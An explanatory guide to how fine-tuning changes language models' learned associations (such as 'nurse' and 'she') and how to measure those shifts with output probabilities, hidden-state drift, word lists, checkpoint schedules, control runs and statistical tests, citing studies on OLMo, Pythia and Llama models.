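# How fine-tuning changes a language model's learned associations, and how to measure the change

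## What a learned association is and what fine-tuning can do to it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every item in its vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. It learns these probabilities from very large amounts of text in a first stage of training called pretraining. In the process, it learns which words tend to occur together, such as "nurse" with "hospital", "Milan" with "Italy" and, because the pairing is common in the text, "nurse" with "she". Such a link is called a learned association. Developers usually train the model further before releasing it, so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does one job well. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change the model's associations, including ones the developers didn't intend to change.

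### From text to probabilities

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) from a table with one row per vocabulary item. The embedding of "nurse" is therefore the same in every sentence. A stack of layers then works on it. Each layer adds two things to the vector: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the step as

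h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l and a(l) and f(l) are the two additions. These vectors are the hidden states. The hidden state of "nurse", unlike its embedding, depends on the words that came before. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the end of the text by a second table, which yields a score for every vocabulary item, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

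The numbers in the tables and layers are the model's weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The Allen Institute for AI saved one at least every 1,000 steps for one of its open models and published 267 of them, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Much of the evidence below comes from only two or three checkpoints, one of which is the starting model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under study.

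Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the answer a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

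Each of these methods can update all the weights (full fine-tuning) or leave the originals frozen and train small low-rank additions to some of them (LoRA). LoRA can still damage associations the model already has, though in one experiment it did less damage than full fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on those other facts peaked at about 93%, then fell to 78.0% by the end of full fine-tuning and to 83.4% with LoRA in the better of two settings. With that LoRA setting, the model learned the new facts as well as it did with full fine-tuning.

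### Three readings of one association

Take the occupation "nurse" and the pronoun "she", in a model whose numbers are all invented here.

The association is visible in the model's output. The model gives "she" a probability of 0.40 after "The nurse said that" and 0.08 after "The engineer said that", so changing the occupation from engineer to nurse makes "she" five times as likely.

One can also measure the association by how close the two words' vectors are. The usual measure is the cosine, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If "nurse" is (3, 4), "she" is (4, 3) and "he" is (4, −3), then the cosine of "nurse" and "she" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the cosine of "nurse" and "he" is (12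 − 12) / 25 = 0.

Or one can look for the concept *female* in the hidden state that "nurse" produces. An analyst collects hidden states from sentences about women and from sentences about men and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a concept direction, along which the two groups differ. Suppose that the hidden states of "nurse", in 100 sentences with no pronoun or name in them, fall on the female side 90 times. The word alone has then put something about gender into the model's internal state. (A simple classifier that does this sorting is a probe.)

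These readings can disagree because they are taken at different stages of the computation. The vectors in the embedding table don't reflect any context. A hidden state in a middle layer may contain information that later layers never use. The output probability is specific to one prompt, and "The bearded nurse said that" would give a different one. Two readings of the output can also disagree. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, describe models that reject the premise when asked whether men are better at leadership, but may still favour male candidates for leading positions.

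The scales also differ, and a cosine means little by itself. Kaplan and colleagues made up place names by recombining pieces of real ones ("Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena) and compared them with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Before any fine-tuning, the made-up names had an average cosine of 0.71 with real cities in the last layer, and the random identifiers had 0.45. In this comparison, 0.45 is therefore the baseline rather than a sign of moderate association. A statement that an association "fell by half" is incomplete without the measure used, the prompt or layer, and something to compare with.

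### Where the idea of measuring associations came from

Psychologists had already faced the comparison problem. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, in which a person sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. The person first practises telling flowers from insects, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones, and then does both tasks together, with flowers and pleasant words sharing a key. After practising with the flower and insect keys reversed, the person does the combined task again, this time with insects and pleasant words sharing a key. People sort faster when they already associate the categories that share a key, and the score is the difference in speed between the two combined tasks. When names typical of Black and white Americans replaced the flowers and insects, white subjects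 who described themselves as unprejudiced still sorted faster when white names shared a key with pleasant words.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the design to word embeddings and reproduced a range of the human results in a model trained on web text. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures closeness between vectors instead of response time. It keeps the double comparison, so it can score whether flowers are closer to pleasantness than insects are, but not whether flowers are pleasant. Psychologists still disagree about how well the original test measures people's attitudes, so sharing its name doesn't make a language model's score more credible.

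### Drift and association shift

Drift is how far a model's hidden states for the same text move between two checkpoints. It is usually measured as 1 minus the average cosine between a text's hidden state before and after fine-tuning. An association shift is a change in how two concepts relate to each other. People often confuse the two, but the toy vectors show how they differ.

If the whole invented space rotates by 90 degrees, "nurse" moves from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and "she" from (4, 3) to (−3, 4). The cosine between the old and new "nurse" is 0, so drift is 1, which suggests that nothing of the original remains. But the cosine between the new "nurse" and the new "she" is still (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, because both rotated together. If later layers rotate to match, the output need not change either. Average drift can also be low despite a large change to one word. If one word in a thousand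 rotates by 90 degrees and the rest don't move, average drift is 0.001, but that word's associations may be unrecognisable.

Kaplan and colleagues observed something close to this separation. They taught the model 10,000 facts of the form "Bergadena is in Greece" and, in another run, 10,000 with random identifiers as the places. In both runs, they measured how much the hidden states of real entities outside the training data drifted in a middle layer. Drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch (one pass through the data) of both runs, while the model was learning the question format. With identifiers, it stayed at about 5%, and accuracy on known facts dropped by only 2.1 percentage points. With name-like places, drift rose further to about 11%, and accuracy dropped by 10.3 points.

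They also measured how much the cosines between pairs of known entities had changed. Rotating all the entities together would leave these cosines the same. Ordinary training on the name-like places changed them by about 0.07 on average. A variant that penalises departures from an earlier checkpoint's output probabilities changed them by 0.02, with drift again near 5%. The first 5% of drift looks mostly like the entities moving together, and the excess like entities moving relative to one another. These results come from one small model, one layer and one kind of fact, so 5% is not a general threshold for harmless drift.

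*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that many linguistic features in the embeddings peak after roughly 15% of pretraining, yet the embeddings keep changing long afterwards. Between step 20,000 and the last checkpoint, at step 142,000, a summary score stayed flat while particular pairs of words shifted. The pairs that moved closest together were rare technical nouns and their plurals.

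### What can happen to one association

Fine-tuning can strengthen an association, weaken it, spread it to contexts where it wasn't taught, hide it from the output while leaving it inside the model, or move it to a different direction in hidden-state space. Each outcome produces a different pattern of readings. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, the training data mention nurses but never bakers. The "old" gender classifier comes from the starting model, and the "new" one from the fine-tuned checkpoint.

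| State of the association | "she" after "The nurse said that" | "she" after "The baker said that" | "Nurse" sentences on the female side, old classifier | Same, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.15 | 90% | 90% |
| Strengthened | 0.70 | 0.15 | 97% | 97% |
| Weakened | 0.20 | 0.15 | 62% | 62% |
| Spread | 0.70 | 0.45 | 97% | 97% |
| Hidden | 0.20 | 0.15 | 90% | 90% |
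| Moved | 0.40 | 0.15 | 52% | 90% |

Someone who tests only the nurse prompt cannot tell whether the association was weakened or hidden, or whether it was strengthened or spread, and will not notice if it moved. Real cases are seldom this clear-cut, and several of these outcomes can occur at once.

Often the whole purpose of fine-tuning is to strengthen an association. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how many harmful requests Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, refused. The pretrained version refused 21% and the fully post-trained version refused 98%.

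The made-up towns show spreading and weakening in a single event. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to give wrong countries for real cities such as Milan. The new link to Greece had leaked, and the old link to Italy lost out. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that files each answer under its subject's vector. A training step on Bergadena then changes the score of "Greece" for Milan by

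(a term that depends on the answers) × (the dot product of the vectors for Bergadena and Milan)

so the leak grows with the closeness of the two names inside the model. Their measurements fit. Names in which they replaced one token with a piece of random identifier had a cosine of 0.64 with real cities and cost 7.2 points of accuracy; with two such tokens the figures were 0.58 and 3.8. Both lie between the pure identifiers and the pure name-like places, in the right order. By their own account the theory predicts only orderings, but an ordering that one can compute before training is already useful: it tells an analyst which neighbours to test.

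A test of outputs is most likely to mislead when fine-tuning hides an association without removing it. Du and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2024) that used direct preference optimization, a common form of preference optimization, to make a model less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic text stayed in the model, but training added small offsets that bypass them, so the output looked as though the association had gone.

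The evidence on whether post-training moves directions is mixed. In the Llama models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was very different before and after post-training. When Du and colleagues erased the post-trained model's own direction from its hidden states, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. Erasing the pretrained model's direction from the post-trained model left them at 95%. But the direction may not have moved. In the pretrained model, erasing its own direction only cut refusals from 21% to 17%, so that direction had little effect on refusals to begin with, and post-training may have built a new mechanism instead of moving an old one. The direction that separates true from false statements stayed much the same in these models.

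Results for reinforcement learning are equally mixed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a publicly released version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Reasoning questions and factual questions remained perfectly separable in the hidden states, but the cosine between the old and new separating directions was only about 0.45. The study used 400 examples, and a classifier using only the questions' vocabulary also separated the groups almost perfectly. The distinction was therefore easy to preserve, which makes the rotation the more interesting result. *Capsule Lens* (2026) followed individual concepts through 200 steps of reinforcement learning and found much smaller changes. At a late layer, the plotted directions ended only 0.018 to 0.033 from where they began in cosine distance, compared with about 0.55 in Nabi's study. The models,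 concepts and training differ too much to explain the discrepancy, so an analyst has to check the direction each time.

### Intended and unintended shifts

A shift is intended if the trainer set out to produce it and unintended otherwise. The definition refers to the trainer's aim because measuring a shift cannot show whether it was intended. A weaker link between "nurse" and "she" could be the goal of one project and an accident in another, and look identical in the weights. Unintended shifts are not always harmful. A trainer who set out to weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" may welcome a weaker link between "secretary" and "she" as well.

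Post-training is also meant to leave some things unchanged. Du and colleagues list what people expect of it: better truthfulness, more refusal of harmful requests, a changed level of confidence, and unchanged factual knowledge. Ordinary instruction tuning can fail to preserve that knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a standard set of instructions with answers. As intended, a judge model preferred its answers to the reference answers more often after tuning, 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%. But its accuracy on facts it had known rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%.

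The size of the unintended shift depends on the baseline. The score fell 7.4 points from its peak and 2.6 points from the starting model, and the smaller drop is about six of the test's 229 questions. The early rise probably reflects practice in answering questions more than new knowledge, which is a reason to measure from the peak. Measuring from the starting model shows whether the released model is worse than the one it came from. A trainer can settle the choice before seeing the result by writing down, before the run, which associations should change, which should not, and which checkpoint to compare against.

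## Planning the measurement: checkpoints, word lists and controls

Before training begins, the analyst chooses the starting model, the word lists, the schedule for saving checkpoints, the control runs and the statistical test, in that order. Checkpoints that weren't saved during training are lost, and a list of word pairs drawn up after seeing the results tends to contain the pairs whose associations changed.

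### The starting model

A release's name does not reliably identify the weights it was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026) compares a base model, a supervised fine-tuned model and a preference-trained model in each of seven lineages. The InternLM2 lineage has two base models, internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b. The fine-tuned model came from internlm2-base-7b, while internlm2-7b had further pretraining. Using internlm2-7b as the starting model would have mixed the effect of that pretraining into the measured shift. A mismatch remained in the SmolLM2 lineage because the fine-tuned release lists a parent with an 8,000-token context, but the study used the published base model.

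When post-training has several stages, each stage has its own starting model. The *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists the stages for one open model as supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. A study of the reinforcement learning stage should compare the final model with the preference-optimized model, because a comparison with the base model would measure the combined effect of all three stages.

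### Four word lists

Suppose a trainer wants to weaken the link between "nurse" and "she" by fine-tuning on stories about male nurses. Before the run, the trainer writes four lists of associations. Targets are those the training should change. Consequences should change along with the targets, although the training data don't teach them directly. Neighbours are related to the targets but should stay the same, and unrelated controls have nothing to do with the training. The table has one pair from each list, with invented frequencies and token counts.

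| List | Example pair | Uses per million words | Tokens | Prediction | What a failed prediction suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | nurse – she | 31 and 4,000 | 1 and 1 | Weaker | The training had too little effect |
| Consequences | nurse – her | 31 and 3,900 | 1 and 1 | Weaker | The model learned one wording only |
| Neighbours | widow – she | 28 and 4,000 | 1 and 1 | Unchanged | The change spread to words that are female by definition |
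| Unrelated controls | piano – music | 33 and 290 | 1 and 1 | Unchanged | The training disturbed the model generally |

The pair "secretary" and "she" could go on the list of neighbours or the list of consequences. It is a neighbour if the trainer wants to change only the association for nurses, and a consequence if the aim is to loosen the link between occupations and gender. Assigning the pair to a list before the run avoids the temptation to choose afterwards based on which way it moved.

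To choose the neighbours, the trainer can compute which words lie closest to the targets inside the starting model, since Kaplan and colleagues found that leaks grow with that closeness. The unrelated controls are needed because damage can also reach far from the training data. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned many pretraining checkpoints of a small model. Training on classification tasks lowered scores on generation tasks, such as summarising, by 61.4% on average, while training on generation left classification scores about the same. These results are for whole tasks, not word pairs, but a trainer who had tested only classification would have missed the loss.

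The words on the four lists should be about equally common, because frequency explains much of how a language model treats a word. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar it is in meaning to its context. This result describes probabilities during pretraining, so it doesn't prove that rare and common words respond differently to fine-tuning, but it does make comparisons between lists with different word frequencies hard to interpret. Similarity scores can also reflect frequency, and one set of them correlated with it at 0.67 to 0.69. The trainer should also count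 each word in the fine-tuning data, because exposure alone can make a word more likely. When an exact match is impossible, as it often is for words as common as "she", the write-up should report the frequencies.

Words should also have the same number of tokens, ideally one. The probability of a three-token word is a product of three probabilities, so a change in any of them changes the score. Michaelov and colleagues kept only words that were a single token in every model they tested. A word's probability also depends on what could follow it. After "I love", the model may give "book" a high probability because "book clubs" is a sensible continuation. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore included the full stop and compared the scores of "book." and "books.".

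Associations should also be matched on starting strength, since one at a probability of 0.98 has almost no room to grow. The word lists should be long. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, ran three gender-bias benchmarks on models that differed only in their random seeds, and the scores varied widely. They attribute the variation more to the benchmarks, which may be too small or contain poor items, than to real differences in bias. A rough minimum is 20 words per category, which He, Shen and colleagues (2026) required in *Learning to Read Out* when they tested whether a model's output table (which turns hidden states into vocabulary scores) had learned word categories.

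### When to save

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss a brief change. Suppose the probability of "she" after a prompt about a nurse rises from 0.40 to 0.75 by step 60, then settles at 0.50 by step 500. An analyst with a checkpoint every 500 steps would see only an increase from 0.40 to 0.50 and miss the peak.

In Pythia, a family of open models, He and colleagues found that the output table reorganises during pretraining between roughly step 512 and step 1,600 of 143,000. If the trainer saves every 1,000 steps, only one checkpoint falls inside that short window.

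The usual remedy is to save checkpoints often at the start and less often later. OpenEuroLLM's *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* does this for a supervised fine-tuning run of 42,856 steps. Its 20 checkpoints are 500 to 1,000 steps apart at first and almost 5,000 apart at the end, but the first comes after about half a billion tokens. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* covers the beginning of training for a larger model, with checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. How often to save depends on the length of the run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used runs of 40 steps and saved every five steps, which was enough to show that the model learned the task before the harmful behaviour appeared.

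For a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps, a reasonable schedule is step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, then every 100 steps from 200 to 1,000. That makes 18 checkpoints. If they were evenly spaced, the first one after step 0 would be at step 59.

Saving checkpoints only at the start would miss later changes too. *Pythia* (2023) reports that in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on a task became correlated with the frequency of its terms in the training data only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Accuracy can also reverse suddenly late in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on simple sums. The worked examples had the answers 1, 2, 3, so continuing the pattern gave a wrong answer to the next sum. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining,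 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Someone who had saved only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

Such swings may be rarer in ordinary association tests. Wen and colleagues designed their prompts to elicit a shallow pattern, and the same models were stable on ten common datasets. One more training step also changed the probabilities very little. An easy precaution is to save a second checkpoint a few dozen steps after each important late checkpoint. If results from the two differ by more than the noise, neither represents that stage of training.

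Storage limits how many checkpoints a run can keep. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes per checkpoint, so the 18 checkpoints above take about 250 gigabytes. With LoRA, the trainer needs to save only the small set of added weights, so frequent checkpoints take little space. A few checkpoints should include the optimizer's state (the running averages that set the size of each update) so that someone can later resume the run from them.

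### Public models with intermediate checkpoints

Many questions don't need a new pretraining run, because three families of open models come with checkpoints from along the way.

| Family | Stages with public checkpoints | Spacing | Gap to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters) | Pretraining | Step 0, then doubling from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 | No post-training |
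| OLMo 2 | Pretraining, and some of the post-training | Every 1,000 steps up to 36,000 in a special 1B release; every 60 steps up to 360 for the 7B Instruct model | Few checkpoints in post-training |
| OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) | Pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension and post-training | About every 4 billion tokens in 7B pretraining | Nothing between the untrained model and step 1,000 |

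Pythia's checkpoints record early learning in the most detail. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models began to prefer correct word forms by about 100 million tokens, near step 50. They could not date this change in OLMo 3 because its first checkpoint after step 0 comes at about 4 billion tokens. The 1B release of OLMo 2 has its first checkpoint after about 2 billion tokens. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 early checkpoints from that release.

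OLMo 3 is the better choice for studying post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining on selected data such as mathematics and code, and 50 or 100 billion to help the model handle longer texts. Three branches then start from the base model. One learns to reason at length and another to answer directly, each through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. An analyst can use it to examine whether reinforcement learning shifts an association by itself or only after supervised fine-tuning.

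A public model family gives the analyst the pretraining text and intermediate checkpoints, whereas a company's private run would normally give an outsider only the final model and perhaps its base. The analyst can count how often "nurse" and "she" occur together in that text, which makes proper frequency matching possible, and can apply one fine-tuning recipe to several starting points. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to two OLMo 3 checkpoints, taken at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens. The earlier one then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. A shift measured from one starting model may therefore not recur from another, even in the same family.

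Public training records can contain errors. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints might not match the published order of the training data. Anyone who wants to link a shift to the text the model had just been trained on should first check that the checkpoints and the data order match.

### Control runs, seeds and the noise floor

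A comparison with the starting model cannot separate the effect of the training content from the effect of training as such. Any fine-tuning makes a model more used to a certain format, length and tone. A matched control run is a second run from the same starting model with the same number of examples, the same format and the same settings, but without the content under study. For the nurse project, the control stories could be equally long stories about nurses with no pronouns in them. Suppose the probability of "she" falls from 0.40 to 0.22 in the main run and from 0.40 to 0.34 in the control (invented numbers). The effect of the content is then

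(0.22 − 0.40) − (0.34 − 0.40) = −0.12

and a third of the apparent drop came from fine-tuning on nurse stories of any kind.

Kaplan and colleagues' random place identifiers were a control of this sort, because they changed only the names and kept the question format the same. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) took a treated OLMo 2 model and its control through a whole pipeline with the same post-training settings. The control for a reinforcement learning experiment called OlmoLogic was *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, which had the same total step budget but none of the added logic problems. According to its model card, 1,850 more steps on the old data improved instruction following. Without the control, researchers could have attributed that improvement to the logic problems.

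Another control for reinforcement learning keeps the same questions but makes the reward random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this on eight checkpoints from two model families, with eight random-reward runs and two correct-reward runs per checkpoint. It warns that comparing the best scores of the two groups is unfair, because eight runs have more chances than two to produce a high score by luck.

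That warning is one reason to repeat every run with several random seeds. In fine-tuning, the seed sets the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the initial values of the added weights. van der Wal and colleagues pretrained nine extra copies of each of five Pythia sizes on the same data, changing only the initial weights and how the data were shuffled into batches. Average accuracy was similar across copies, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. Fine-tuning runs share their starting weights, so they should differ less, but an analyst with only one run can't tell whether it is an outlier.

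Prompts should also vary, because results can depend on how closely a prompt matches the training format. Sun and Dredze tested fine-tuned models with the training format, with a bare input and output, and with a written instruction. The bare format did worst, and matching the training format mattered a lot for models fine-tuned from early pretraining checkpoints. So a higher probability of "he" after "The nurse said that" may occur only because the prompt resembles the training stories. Each pair should have several paraphrases, written before the run, including some that look nothing like the fine-tuning data.

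The noise floor is the difference that appears when nothing has changed. The analyst finds it by measuring the starting model twice and comparing the results. The second measurement should use a fresh set of paraphrases or, if the score comes from generated answers, a fresh sample of answers, because computing the same probabilities from the same prompts would give almost identical numbers and a misleading floor near zero. If the two measurements of the nurse association differ by 0.04, a shift of 0.03 after fine-tuning can't be distinguished from noise. Adding more items can sometimes make a noisy test usable. Ettinger and colleagues did this for their benchmarks and dropped some of the noisiest ones. All checkpoints should run at the same numerical precision, because Ai2 warns that the 8-bit version of its model is more sensitive to data types.

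### Runs, words and many tests

The unit of analysis is one independent observation. Checkpoints from one training run aren't independent, because each inherits nearly all its weights from the one before. If an early batch of data happens to strengthen the association between "nurse" and "he", every later checkpoint may show it, and treating twenty checkpoints as separate observations would then count the same chance effect twenty times.

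Treating checkpoints from the same run as independent observations can make a doubtful result look certain. Suppose three main runs show shifts of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 on an association score after subtracting each run's own control, and each shift stays the same across 20 checkpoints (invented numbers). The mean shift is 0.30. Treating the 60 values as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.34. Treating each run as one observation gives an interval of −0.20 to 0.80, which includes zero.

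A related error can arise when comparing curves over training, because any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate. He et al. faced this problem when they tested whether six measures of change peaked together. They shifted each measure in time by a different amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and checked whether the original curves aligned more strongly than the shifted ones. This changes the curves' relative timing but keeps their shapes. The method works better for bursts of change than for steady trends, because wrapping a steady trend creates a jump where its end meets its beginning.

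A bootstrap can account for uncertainty from both the choice of words and the runs. The analyst draws runs at random, allowing repeats, draws words in the same way, and recalculates the average shift. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the 95% interval. All pairs and paraphrases built on a word such as "nurse" should be drawn as a group, because they share whatever is peculiar to that word. With only three runs, the interval is too narrow, so the analyst also needs to check it against an interval calculated directly from the three run averages.

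Even with the right unit, testing many pairs produces false discoveries. If 100 pairs are each tested at the 5% level and fine-tuning changed none of them, about five will still look significant. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If fine-tuning instead changed ten of the pairs and the test detects 80% of real changes, it will on average find eight real changes and 4.5 false ones (5% of the other 90). More than a third of the discoveries (4.5 of 12.5) would then be false.

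The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value of 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005 or less. This keeps the chance of any false discovery below 5%, but misses many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.0005, and accepts every pair up to that point. If the five smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0019 and 0.012, and every later p-value is above its own limit, Bonferroni accepts two pairs and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Pairs that share words may not meet that condition, but there is a stricter version of the procedure for them.

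These thresholds are hard to reach with few runs. A permutation test on words tests whether two lists differ within one model. To test whether the training caused the difference, the analyst has to shuffle the labels "main" and "control" among whole runs. Three runs of each kind allow only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. Getting below 0.0005 requires seven runs of each kind, which allow 3,432 arrangements.

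Few projects can do 14 runs, which is a strong reason for the main test to use the average over each list rather than test each pair. That leaves four tests instead of 100. The plan should also specify which checkpoint the tests will use, since testing 100 pairs at 20 checkpoints would take 2,000 tests. The analyst can still use individual pairs to decide where to look next, as long as they choose the pairs using one half of the prompts and measure them on the other.

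## Measuring associations in the model's output probabilities

The most direct way to measure an association is to give the model a context, such as "The nurse said that", and record the probability of the associated word, using the same context at every checkpoint. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the result contains no sampling noise. Anyone with the saved weights can do this, but outsiders testing a company's chat model often can't see the probabilities and have to work from its answers.

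### Log-probability differences

A rise of 0.01 makes a word eleven times as likely if it started at 0.001 and hardly matters if it started at 0.40. Analysts therefore usually compare logarithms:

change = ln P(word | context, later checkpoint) − ln P(word | context, starting model)

Doubling a probability raises the log-probability by 0.69 and halving it lowers it by 0.69, whatever the starting value. This measure works badly for probabilities near 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the log-probability by only 0.01, although the combined probability of all other words has halved. The log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), are more informative for words this likely, and in this example they rise by 0.70.

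A word can also lose probability to words unrelated to the association. Suppose the starting model gives "she" 0.40 and "he" 0.10 after "The nurse said that", and fine-tuning on stories full of names lowers these to 0.20 and 0.05 because names now take up more of the probability. The log-probability of "she" has fallen by 0.69, but "she" is still four times as likely as "he". A better measure of which gender the model associates with nurses is ln P(she) − ln P(he), which is 1.39 both before and after fine-tuning. The same difference after "The engineer said that" serves as a control, since a general shift towards female pronouns would show up there too.

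### Words of several tokens

The probability of a word split into several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose a model splits "vermilion" into three tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.9 and 0.99 (invented numbers). If training raises the first to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, the whole word becomes ten times as likely.

Some studies average over tokens instead. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, followed several keywords in a paragraph at once by their perplexity,

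perplexity = exp(−(1/k) × the sum of the k log-probabilities)

where k is the number of keyword positions and a lower value means that the model finds the keywords less surprising. Averaging over the three tokens of "vermilion" would turn the tenfold change into a 2.2-fold one, because two tokens were nearly certain already. This does no harm when following one word through training, but it distorts comparisons between words of different lengths.

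Measuring the probability of only a word's first token can give misleading results, because other words may begin with the same token. A stray space at the end of a prompt can also change the result, because many models treat "she" with a space in front as a different token from "she" without one.

### Choosing contexts

Besides paraphrases, the contexts should include the sentence the model was trained on, to test whether it learned the text, and sentences about something else, to test whether the association has spread. Each context should end where the associated word could naturally come next. For example, a color naturally follows "The color of the sand typically is". After "The sand was", most of the probability goes to other kinds of words, so a change in the score may have nothing to do with color.

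The contexts should also cover a range of starting probabilities, because a word's starting probability limits how far it can rise. For chat models, the analyst must decide whether to present the context as plain text or inside the markers that set off a user's turn, and then use the same format at every checkpoint.

### One new text and how far it spreads

The most thorough study of spreading comes from Google DeepMind. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one new text at a time and measured what happened to a keyword elsewhere. They used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to produce 1,320 short texts, a collection they call Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords:

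- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Every keyword has 110 texts, ten each of 11 kinds, which range from true facts through fantastical stories and falsehoods to scrambled words.

One of the texts is about hurricanes and ends with the claim that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this effect priming, and they compute two scores:

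memorization score = P after(keyword | its own text) / P before(keyword | its own text)

priming score = the average, over the test contexts, of P after(keyword | test context) / P before(keyword | test context)

"Its own text" is everything before the keyword in the training text. The test contexts share the keyword's theme, so the contexts for "vermilion" are about the colours of other things. A score of 1 means no change. To check that the priming score reflects what the model writes, the researchers also sampled ten tokens at a time and counted how often the keyword appeared, and the two measures agreed.

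Each new text had its own run of ordinary training, either instruction fine-tuning on Alpaca or further pretraining on Wikipedia. During the run, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 consecutive batches with Alpaca, or 40 with Wikipedia. Training used the Adam optimizer with a constant learning rate of 0.00005. The models were two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version of it called FLAN, Gemma-2b and Llama-7b.

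Sun and colleagues then tested whether eight properties measured before training could predict the priming, including the text's length, its reading difficulty and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its text before training. In all the model families they tested, keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while those above it caused very little. The 110 texts for a keyword share the same test contexts, and so the same "before" probabilities in the denominator of the priming score. A small denominator therefore can't explain why one text about vermilion primes more than another, though it could distort a comparison between vermilion and Canada.

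An analyst can use this result before fine-tuning by running the starting model over the training data once and finding the words it gives a probability below 0.001. These words are good candidates for the list of neighbours to test. The cutoff is based on observations of 12 keywords, so a word at 0.002 can't be assumed safe.

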